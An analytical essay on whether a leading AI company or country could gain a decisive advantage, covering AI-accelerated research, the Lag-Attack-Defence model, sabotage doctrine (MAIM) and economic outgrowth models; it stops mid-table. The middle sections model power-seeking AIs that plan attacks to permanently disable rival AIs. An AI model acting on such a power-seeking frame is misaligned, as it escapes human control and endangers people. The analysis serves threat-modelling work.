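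OpenAI's figures show a similar increase in use. Willison describes a chart of the median OpenAI researcher's daily AI use, measured by cost, which rose from close to zero in February 2026 to around $150 in June and about $600 by late August. The company also says the share of its research computing power going to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

These figures show that researchers find AI useful, but they don't measure how much faster research has become. An engineer with an AI agent may write eight times as much code and still wait three weeks for an experiment to finish. Some of the code may also be for small projects that nobody would have bothered with before. A closer measure is whether AI makes good research decisions. Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do next with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's choice was better 64 per cent of the time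 in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic staff estimated roughly 4 times. People are not very good at judging this effect. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced software developers using early-2025 AI tools took longer to finish their work.

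Cunningham and colleagues used the higher estimate to test whether AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On their assumptions, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9 per cent, well below the threshold.

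That result depends heavily on *r*, which they took to be 1. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would be about 8 per cent, which the fourfold gain would just exceed. But Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4 per cent a point, and *r* would need to be around 3.6 for the loop to sustain itself. It probably isn't doing so yet, though the margin is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit of each extra point to rise, because early models hardly helped researchers and recent ones help a good deal.

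METR's task lengths don't show whether a feedback loop has begun either. Their doubling time has shortened since 2023, as it would if one had, but the companies were also hiring rapidly and using much more computing power to train their models. Tadepalli attributes only 46 per cent of the growth in task length to better software, and much of that would have come from human researchers. A feedback loop would be easier to recognise if progress kept accelerating after growth in staff and computing power had slowed.

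Even a real acceleration might stop quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until progress is limited by another part that it can't improve. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can make only the first more efficient. The whole process can't become more than twice as efficient, however much the first stage improves. The leader would gain an advantage during the spurt, but its rival could have the same spurt a few months later and catch up.

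AI might also become much better at improving AI without becoming equally good at other things. It learns fastest where a computer can check the result, such as in code and many kinds of mathematics. It could be slower to improve at running a business or planning a war, where results take months to appear and the same situation can't be rerun. An AI company could then be well ahead of its rivals at AI research but only slightly ahead at the work that would give it power over others.

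In a METR (2026) note, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's authors, call their calculation a very loose first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more hardware, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, was 8 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor unaided would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because an AI might be able to build its successor but not much faster than people would.

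### What today's close race implies

The leading companies are now close enough that a new release can change which of them is ahead. This is only weak evidence against an eventual single winner, because people who expect one would also predict a close race at this stage. Suppose the chance of a close race now was 80 per cent if there was eventually going to be a single winner and 90 per cent if there wasn't. Somebody who initially thought the two outcomes equally likely should then lower their estimate of the chance of a single winner only from 50 to 47 per cent.

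OpenAI's early lead gives a little more evidence, because its competitors caught up even though AI was already improving quickly. People did nearly all the research then, and a company could learn a good deal from its competitors' papers, products and former employees. This is a reason to expect rivals to keep catching up while research works this way, but it is much weaker evidence about a period in which AI does the research and the leader keeps its best systems to itself.

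If two companies automate their research within a month of each other, the first has little time to benefit from its lead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that all the major American laboratories will automate much of their research over the same period, and that each one's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of it AI. If that happens, the laboratories may all speed up enormously while staying about as close together as before.

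But the companies might not reach full automation at the same time. Ninety per cent automation may be much less useful than complete automation, because people would still have to do the last tenth, which would hold up the rest. A company that solved the last few problems three months before its competitors could gain far more from those three months than from any earlier lead of the same length. The gap between companies that had stayed close throughout 2026 could then widen quite suddenly.

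Comparisons of published models may also miss part of the lead. Willison guesses that the steep rise in OpenAI's use of AI began in late July 2026 because its researchers had gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which the public could not use until September. If he is right, they had the model for about a month before anyone outside the company could compare it with others. That delay matters little when capability doubles every four months, but if it doubled every week, outsiders could miss a sixteenfold gain in a month.

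Differences in benchmark scores are also hard to convert into time. Stanford's 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models doesn't show how many months separate them, because a small gap can take a long time to close on a test where progress is slow. The Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to interpret. Anthropic's best models gained 16 points on it in about a year and a half, so one point represents roughly a month of the company's recent progress. If the company soon gained a point every week, a rival that stayed one point behind would be about a week behind instead of a month.

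The estimates of *r* may also be too high for a project working alone, because they come from an industry in which every company has used other companies' discoveries. Suppose a laboratory gets half its useful ideas from elsewhere, and the industry as a whole has an *r* slightly above 1. If the laboratory stopped sharing its own ideas and its rivals responded by hiding theirs, it would have to discover for itself much of what it used to copy. Progress could then slow in every laboratory, even though it would have accelerated if they had kept learning from one another.

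This makes it somewhat more likely that the whole industry accelerates than that one company pulls far ahead. A leader could still get far ahead without a powerful feedback loop if it automated its research several months before its rivals and progress immediately became eight or ten times faster. Its advantage might last only until a rival automated too, so what it could do in those few months would matter more than the size of its lead in ten years.

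## Whether a leader could disable its rivals before they can defend themselves

A leader with a lead of a few months would have limited time to act, and the most direct use of that time would be to disable every rival before any could defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think humanity would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one, model the outcome as a race between the leader's attack and its rival's defence.

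### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The simplest version has two AIs that act on their own, seek power and can improve themselves. It describes their contest with four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from an AI's creation until it is free to pursue its goals and able to plan an attack or a defence. This is narrower than the usual meaning of takeoff, since the AI need not be superintelligent by the end.
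- Lag time (LT) is how much later the second AI's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence in place, and fails completely against one that has. Counting from the creation of the first AI, the leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time (TT + AT). Its rival is safe after the lag time plus its own takeoff and defence times (LT + TT + DT). Takeoff time cancels out, so the leader wins if AT < LT + DT. A rival that could defend as fast as the leader could attack would still lose because of its lag.

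The leader wins if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use an example to show why limiting the AIs' resources might prevent a single winner. If an attack took 100 days, a defence 50 and the lag was 51, the rival would be safe after 101 days, so the leader would win by one day. If scarcity made attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days, but the rival would be safe after 126 (the 51-day lag plus 75 days for the defence).

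They also calculate the chance of a single winner when the times are uncertain, treating each as normally distributed. The leader wins if its margin, LT + DT − AT, is above zero. The table shows their two cases, assuming their numbers are in days, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Leader's average margin | Chance of one winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
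| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | +57 | nearly 100% |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 | about 0.3% |

With a 60-day lag, the leader can finish its attack almost two months before its rival is safe. With a 15-day lag and a slow attack, it finishes 12 days too late on average. The standard deviation of that margin is about 4.4 days (the square root of 3² + 3² + 1²), so the leader would finish in time in about three cases in a thousand.

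The small standard deviations make both results look more certain than they should, because nobody could know the length of an unprecedented attack to within a few days. If the standard deviations in the 15-day case were 7 days for the lag and 12 days for the attack, the same averages would give the leader about a 19 per cent chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't claim to know the real values, but they tentatively argue that attacks will probably be quicker than both defences and the lag.

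### When a longer lead makes attacks faster

Takeoff time cancels out of the model only because it is assumed to be the same for both AIs. Suppose the rival's takeoff starts 30 days after the leader's, an attack takes 20 days and a defence takes 5. With equal takeoffs, the leader can strike 15 days before its rival is safe. But if the leader's takeoff lasts 90 days because its developers stop to check their work, and a careless rival's lasts 60, the rival is safe on day 95 and the leader can't strike until day 110. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that well-aligned systems might face an "alignment tax" of this sort.

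The result also leaves open whether a single winner is more likely if AI improves quickly. Bostrom gives an example, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss, of a project that is six months ahead of its rival and takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It spends nine months reaching the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three months on the rest. The leader has a strong superintelligence in month 12, but its rival's AI doesn't start doing most of the work of improving itself until month 15. This large gap in ability makes no difference in the Lag-Attack-Defence model, which assumes that an attack takes the same time however far ahead the attacker is.

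A rough correction is to let capability shorten the attack. Suppose an attack on an equal takes 30 days, and an attacker twice as capable as its target needs half as long. With a lag of 15 days and a defence time of 3 days, the attack must take less than 18 days to succeed. If capability doubles every four months, a 15-day lead only shortens the attack to about 27 days, and the rival is safe. If capability doubles every 15 days, the attack takes 15 days and the leader wins. The leader wins only if the doubling time is shorter than about 20 days.

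The necessary lead also shrinks. With a fixed attack time of 30 days, the leader needs a lead of more than 27 days, but if capability doubles every 15 days, it needs only a little over 13. So fast progress helps the leader even when it doesn't lengthen the lead. However, this correction probably overstates the attacker's advantage. An AI that thought twice as fast might find flaws in a rival's software in half the time, but a factory wouldn't deliver its drones any sooner.

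### Whether the leader would choose to attack

In later versions of the model, the AIs decide whether to attack by weighing the chance of success against what they would gain or lose. If *p* is the chance of success, and *V*, *F* and *N* are the values the leader places on victory, failure and not attacking, it attacks when *p* is greater than (*N* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*). With values of 100 for victory, 10 for not attacking and 0 for failure, the leader attacks if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. If retaliation lowered the value of failure to −200, the chance would have to be above 70 per cent.

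Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a successful attack to be far better for the leader than leaving its rival alone, and a failed one to be only slightly worse. They therefore expect the leader to attack unless failure would do it great harm. The rival should nearly always prepare a defence, even if the defence probably won't be ready in time, because permanent defeat is much worse than wasted preparation. The rival could also attack first, but this would work only if its attack time plus the lag were shorter than the leader's defence time.

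An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself rather than attack. Suppose it thinks one AI has a six-month lead but gives itself only a 50 per cent chance of being that AI. If it is behind, its attack will probably fail, and a rival may disable it while it is still preparing.

Adding more AIs has a similar effect. To become the only power, the leader has to defeat every rival, and each has its own lag and defence time. If the leader had a 90 per cent chance against each of five rivals, and the results were independent, its chance of defeating all five would be 59 per cent. But if all five ran the same flawed software, one attack might work on all of them, and the leader's chance would be much closer to 90 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think that variety among the AIs offers some protection. They are less sure that having more AI projects would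 be good overall, because it would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build power-seeking AIs.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AIs ignorant of each other's abilities, so that no leader can be confident of winning. This advice assumes that the AIs can't make a deal. Political scientists often think that good information prevents wars, because two sides that know who would win can agree on terms without fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply, following the political scientist James Fearon, that bargaining can fail when each side has a reason to lie about its strength or can't be trusted to keep its word. Concessions from a weaker AI would also make it easier for the leader to attack it later. If Yudkowsky is right that AIs could check each other's promises by reading each other's code, some of these obstacles would disappear and secrecy might do more harm than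 good.

The model describes a fight between computer programs better than a war between countries. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that cybersecurity strongly influenced the model, and that existing models of conflict would be better suited to a contest between AIs and humanity. A country that loses its best AI may still have an army, allies and a securely stored copy of that AI.

### Whether defenders can keep up in cyberspace

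An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each has only enough resources to find a single flaw in a large program, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. Heavy investment can shift the advantage to defenders once they find almost every flaw. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, whom Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite, call this pattern "OD scaling".

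Better tools for both sides may help attackers for quite a long time before they help defenders, as a simple calculation shows. If a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that the defender hasn't. The attacker is almost certain to find one if each side's chance per flaw is 50 per cent. At 99 per cent, the attacker's chance is back to 63 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is about 10 per cent. The models of 2026 are much better at finding flaws than their predecessors, but we can't infer from that alone which side has gained more.

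Software flaws can also stay unfixed long after they are found, a delay that *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, calls "patch lag". A web browser such as Chrome gets frequent updates, but the software that runs a power grid or a waterworks may go without repairs for years or even decades. Its operators may be unable to switch it off for repairs, or the company that wrote it may have gone out of business. An attacker who gained control of enough digital thermostats could turn them on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that could burn out transformers that take years to replace.

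A rival AI laboratory would be a harder target than a waterworks. It runs modern software, employs engineers who can repair it within hours, and has an AI that may be only a few months behind the attacker's. Blacking out a rival's city might be easier for the leader than deleting the rival's model. A blackout would slow the rival, since data centres need electricity, but it would be an open attack on a whole population.

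Defenders' access to good tools depends partly on the leader. If the leader sold its newest model to everyone at once, attackers could start using it while hospitals and power companies were still installing patches. Giving software makers the model a few weeks earlier would shorten the time they were exposed. A leader that wanted to attack would withhold the model, and its rivals would have to rely on their own older ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend that developers look for flaws in their own systems and fix them before those systems become dangerous, so that defenders don't have to start from nothing after takeoff.

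A single cyberattack is also unlikely to disable a rival permanently. An intruder could delete a model or shut down its computers, but the rival could restore an offline copy. Subtle damage might last longer. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so engineers might mistake sabotage for bad luck. An attack that delayed the rival by two months would add two months to the lag and give a second attack a better chance. The Lag-Attack-Defence model has only one round, so it can't represent a leader that wins through repeated attacks. It also can't yet produce a forecast, because nobody seems to have measured how long such attacks and defences would take.

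### Several rivals against one leader

A leader strong enough to defeat any one rival might still lose to several of them together. In multiplayer strategy games about building empires, players combine against whoever is in front, because land funds armies that conquer more land and a small early advantage could otherwise decide the game. European states did much the same in the wars against Louis XIV of France.

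Suppose the leader has a strength of 3 and four rivals have 2 each. The leader could beat any one of them, but a coalition of all four would have a strength of 8. If they all grew at the same rate, the coalition would stay ahead. If the leader doubled its strength every six months and the rivals doubled theirs every year, the leader would overtake the coalition after about 17 months. If the leader doubled every month and the rivals every two months, the coalition would have less than three months to act.

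The calculation assumes the rivals' strengths add up. This is reasonable for soldiers, money and computer chips, but much less so for hacking, because four laboratories that have all missed the same flaw are no safer together than apart. A coalition could still help its members by sharing fixes and computing power, or by sabotaging the leader from several directions.

A coalition also has to know about a project before it can oppose it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how states might behave as superintelligence approaches, describes a hypothetical nuclear-armed country that builds a superintelligence in secret and reveals it only when nobody can resist. Keeping the secret would be easier for states willing to control their employees' movements and messages. Automation might make it easier for every state, since fewer people would need to know about the plan.

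Other countries might not respond quickly even if they discovered the project. In another of the essay's scenarios, they underestimate the danger and accept small concessions, and the leader uses the extra months to get too far ahead to catch. As a precedent, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* cites the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which foreign inspectors first visited two years after a defector revealed it. If AI capability doubled every four months, a two-year delay would allow six doublings, making the leader's AI 64 times as capable.

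The essay also describes a successful coalition, in which the other nuclear powers catch the leader, threaten it and make it join a shared project. It estimates a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try for dominance, and that only a quarter of such attempts would avoid the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Its overall estimates are roughly 17 per cent for a single dominant country, 25 per cent for a lasting balance and 58 per cent for catastrophe. These are one person's guesses, and they don't separately count attempts at dominance that other countries stop in time.

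Even well-informed rivals might fail to cooperate. Each would prefer that the others confront the leader, and the leader could offer one of them early access to its AI in return for staying out. A coalition member might also worry that its partners would use the shared technology to become the next leader. Kokotajlo's worry about leaks from open coalitions also applies here. So the coalition argument, though strong against a leader that grows slowly and in public, is weak against one that needs only a few weeks and has kept its progress secret.

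### Nuclear weapons

A leader that wanted complete domination would have to deal with countries that can destroy its cities. Those countries don't need AI to launch a missile from a submarine. In terms of the Lag-Attack-Defence model, a country whose nuclear weapons could survive a first strike has already completed one kind of defence, however advanced its AI is.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages the leader might gain. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it overpower rivals, perhaps with much better drones or a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure, but not stop their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the nuclear threat, and only this would be a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power.

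The leader might prevent retaliation by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher, by deceiving its enemy's commanders, or by building a missile defence that worked. The United States spent heavily on missile defence through the Strategic Defense Initiative during the Cold War but never came close to a reliable system. A superintelligence might do better, but it would have to succeed almost perfectly the first time, since a few surviving missiles could kill millions of people. It couldn't rehearse the whole attack against a real enemy. It would also need to build and place sensors or interceptors, which would give other countries more time to respond and a chance to notice the preparations.

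Nuclear weapons are less convincing as a deterrent against smaller attacks. A president would be unlikely to start a nuclear war over a corrupted training run, especially if nobody could prove who corrupted it. A leader in AI might therefore hold back its rivals with a series of attacks, each too small to justify nuclear retaliation. Companies have no nuclear weapons, but an American laboratory that sabotaged another would have to fear the police and the courts.

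### The threat of sabotage

Rivals could also try to stop the leader before it could disable them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let another build a superintelligence unopposed, because it would endanger everyone if the builder lost control of it and leave rivals at the builder's mercy if not. They expect each side to threaten to sabotage any project that seems to be heading for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the United States and China.

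Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and get into its offices and its staff's devices.
2. Saboteurs secretly steal a model, degrade its training or make its chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or their power plants, or delete code.
4. Armed forces strike data centres or their power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to attacks on many data centres at once, or to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

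Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be easier to carry out than to prevent. Data centres above ground can't be protected from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and might cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The builder would still have to worry about hackers and disloyal staff, and an enemy could sabotage the site during construction.

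In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, a rival can't do anything until its own AI has finished takeoff. A country with spies and missiles can act before then, so takeoff time matters after all. The country has to notice the project, decide what to do and carry out the sabotage before the leader is ready to strike, which happens after TT + AT. In the earlier case with a 60-day lag and a 6-day attack, the leader was almost sure to win. If its takeoff lasts 90 days, it can strike on day 96, but a rival that needs 60 days to notice, two weeks to decide and a week to act will have stopped it by day 81. If takeoff lasts only 30 days, the leader can strike on day 36, before its rival has noticed the project.

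Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* summarises objections from critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the RAND Corporation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The critics doubt that countries could see what their rivals were doing or agree on what would justify sabotage. They also warn that sabotage could escalate, and argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons in basic ways.

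Rivals' progress is especially hard to see if AI improves mainly through better software. Satellites can find a huge new data centre, but a feedback loop in AI research could run in existing buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that espionage is easy, since a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Such spying might reveal that a company's researchers were excited about their results, but it would be much harder to tell from their messages whether the company was three months or three years from a decisive advantage.

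Nuclear deterrence also gives a country more time to be sure it has been attacked, because its weapons can survive the attack and be used to retaliate afterwards. Sabotage has to happen before the leader is ready, when the evidence may be ambiguous. A country that waits for proof may act too late, but if it acts on suspicion it may bomb a data centre that was only running chatbots. The target might have nuclear weapons and might retaliate. Sabotage might also only delay the project, which could start again elsewhere if it had kept copies of its work.

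The safer kinds of sabotage may also stop working first. As the leader's AI improved, it could search for intruders and repair its own software, which would leave rivals with only missiles. That prospect would give them a reason to act early, while hacking might still be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to develop better cyberweapons for use against AI projects so that they can avoid bombing. They also want data centres built far from cities, and agreements not to fortify those centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

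One recommendation for preventing mistakes is that each side announce which actions it would respond to, and how, and let the other inspect its data centres. AI inspectors might one day protect each side's secrets by reporting only whether a site was obeying the rules. This is nearly the opposite of the advice to keep rivals ignorant of each other's abilities. Openness may make a leader more tempted to attack, because it would know exactly how far ahead it is, but a rival that knows nothing may panic. Openness seems the better choice where rivals can sabotage each other and make agreements, as countries can.

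Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage when they felt their survival was in danger, whether or not anybody had designed a policy around it. This prediction is plausible. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A leader might reasonably gamble that its rivals would also consider an attack and decide against it.

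Sabotage is also hard to justify against a project that never makes an obvious bid for power. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only serve consumers. A company or country could pull ahead for years by selling AI services from such data centres, and bombing those centres might never seem reasonable to its rivals.

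## Whether a leader could outgrow everyone else economically

A country that pulled ahead by selling AI services might never need to disable its rivals. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output through growth alone, without attacking other countries or breaking international norms. He leaves out the possibility that others would intervene by force, and he says his conclusions are tentative.

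### How a larger economy could pull away

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, one that starts twice as large as the other stays twice as large. Davidson thinks AI that could do both mental and physical work would change this by making growth speed up as the economy got bigger. Output would pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

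He models this as hyperbolic growth, in which a bigger economy grows faster. The equation is Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. The table uses a *k* of 0.02 and starting sizes of 1 and 0.5, with time in years.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Ratio if both grew exponentially at the same rate |
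|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 | 2 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.98 | 51 | 2 |

The equation must fail before year 50, because the larger economy would become infinite then. The smaller economy follows the same path 50 years later. That delay stays constant, but the leader grows by more and more during it.

The leader could outgrow everyone else even if its economy took years, rather than weeks, to double. Davidson's example is a country whose output is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If both eventually doubled their output every two years, a 14-year lead would be seven doublings, and the leader would produce 128 times as much as its rival.

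### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each country as if it grew alone. When countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It could then pull ahead even without trade, so it could insist on trade terms that kept it ahead.

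He thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of the world's output because of its lead in AI. His precedent is Britain, whose share grew eightfold, from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's grew eightfold, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce about 73 per cent of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. The precedent is weak because Britain's growth took four centuries and its share never came close to half.

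An alliance could start closer to the threshold. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent. Other allies would add a little more, but a majority that small could disappear if one or two members left.

No country can make everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on specialised companies in several countries, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print them. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of the total, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. He finds a gradual separation more plausible, because output would never have to fall.

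How far a sudden break would set the leader back depends on when it happens. In the table's example, if the larger economy fell to a third of its size in year 40, it would be back where it was in year 20. The same fall in year 49 would set it back only two years. A leader would therefore have good reason to keep trading until its growth was very fast, and its rivals could learn from it during that time.

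### The spread of technology

Davidson considers this learning the most convincing objection to his argument. A leader could plausibly have half of world output and could plausibly accept a temporary loss. But to stop technology from spreading, its government would have to keep overriding its own companies, which could earn more by selling abroad.

Copying is usually easier than inventing, and even a hint can help a great deal. Davidson thinks OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, made it much easier for others to build similar systems, because it included a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question. Robots and chips are even harder to protect from copying, since a buyer can take them apart.

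Selling AI abroad would also move production abroad. AI can supply a great deal of thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, an American AI shows German workers how to build advanced robots with the machines they already have, and those robots build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit, but a single American supplier could charge much more.

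A government could ban such sales, but that would make its country poorer and might drive customers to Chinese AI companies. Davidson thinks the government most likely to try is one in an American-led alliance that wants to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized control of a government might also try.

Kokotajlo replied that he expected diffusion to be much weaker because, as he had said in 2019, people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. The faster technology improved, the further behind a follower with the same delay would fall. He also expected fewer leaks once AIs did the research, because a spy would have hardly any employees to recruit.

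Davidson answered that a follower with capable AI could copy faster too. The remaining disagreement was about how far behind the follower's AI would be. Davidson accepted that in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Copying might then be too slow to matter. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, leaving the follower with nearly equal AI. If building factories and robots still took many years, the follower would then have a chance to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the industrial boom to start earlier and move faster, so the leader would already have more than half of the productive economy by then.

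Kokotajlo's reply is strong if a follower has to reverse-engineer everything by hand, but weaker if the leader's companies sell their best AI abroad, as Davidson expects competing companies to do. A supplier such as ASML might also hold out for a large share of the profits, since it could wait six months and work with the second-placed company instead.

### Later splits, space and a single company

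A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would set a precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on until two were left. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson doubts that this would stop a determined leader. Members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds it more convincing that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

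Growth on Earth would eventually reach the limits of technology, and countries that were behind could then catch up. A leader might avoid this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, it would make its temporary lead permanent. If claiming those resources was a winner-takes-all contest, a country with 60 per cent of world output might end up with nearly all of them. Davidson considers such a contest plausible but doesn't try to settle whether it would happen.

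In an appendix, Davidson asks whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by being the first to automate its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, before a competitor caught up. He estimates the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of equipment and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, reaching $400 trillion would take more than eight and a half years.

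Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year just after human-level AI. He later decided that the company would have more time and much better AI, which made the scenario more plausible, though he still thought it unlikely. A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that would help its rivals. But its government would have strong reasons to intervene, because that much industry could soon produce weapons.

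Even an overwhelming share of world output might not let a country dominate the others. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that such a large economic lead would eventually produce the technology to remove that threat. If so, the leading country would still have to carry out the kind of disarming attack that outgrowing everyone else was supposed to make unnecessary.

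### RAND's model of a lasting advantage

Davidson doesn't calculate how much diffusion it would take to keep a follower in the race. Sytsma (2026) builds a model that can be used to explore this in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the RAND Corporation. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its early lead until the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. This doesn't imply military power or an intention to dominate, and later events could still reverse it.

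The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- Technology is the quality of each bloc's AI.
- Deployment is how much AI each bloc puts to work across its economy.
- Hardware is the chips, data centres and electricity available to run that AI.
- Capital is each bloc's other productive assets, such as factories and machinery.

The gaps normally shrink as the follower copies and invests, but three kinds of feedback can make them grow. In an intelligence explosion, a lead in technology speeds up further progress, which widens the lead. In a "deployment flywheel", using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it, and better AI is worth using more widely. In a hardware reinvestment loop, the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which allow more deployment, better AI and more income.

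When hardware is plentiful, the flywheel widens the lead if βρ > λxλz. β measures how much deployment improves technology, and ρ measures how much better technology increases deployment. The λ terms are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would otherwise close, written as negative numbers. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, each gap would close at 20 per cent a year, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead widens even though technology diffuses quickly.

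The result also depends on whether there is enough hardware and on how quickly investment responds to higher productivity, which gives four cases.

| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts quickly** | The lead widens if technology and deployment reinforce each other faster than diffusion closes the gaps | The lead widens if the leader's extra income pays for new hardware fast enough |
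| **Capital adjusts slowly** | The same condition applies, but differences in income take longer to appear | The lead can widen gradually as technology, hardware and capital build up together |

A shortage of hardware slows the leader without necessarily helping the follower. Sytsma measures each gap as a logarithm, so when the income gap doubles, the ratio of incomes is squared. With successive doublings, a leader twice as rich as its follower becomes 4 times as rich, then 16, then 256. Using the values in the flywheel illustration and assuming capital adjusts quickly, the gap doubles in about a year when hardware is plentiful and in about four and a half years when it is scarce.

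Almost any feedback that persists in such a model eventually produces an extreme result. Sytsma notes that if followers found it easier to catch up as the gap grew, the lead could be very large but limited instead of growing endlessly.

### How often the lead keeps widening

Because most of these quantities are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation). He based some ranges on evidence such as the spread of smartphones and the time it takes to build a chip factory. There was no such evidence for β and ρ, so he let them vary from 0 to 1. The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead, and each run covered 20 years. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

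| Head start | Capital | Lead shrinks | Lead widens, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
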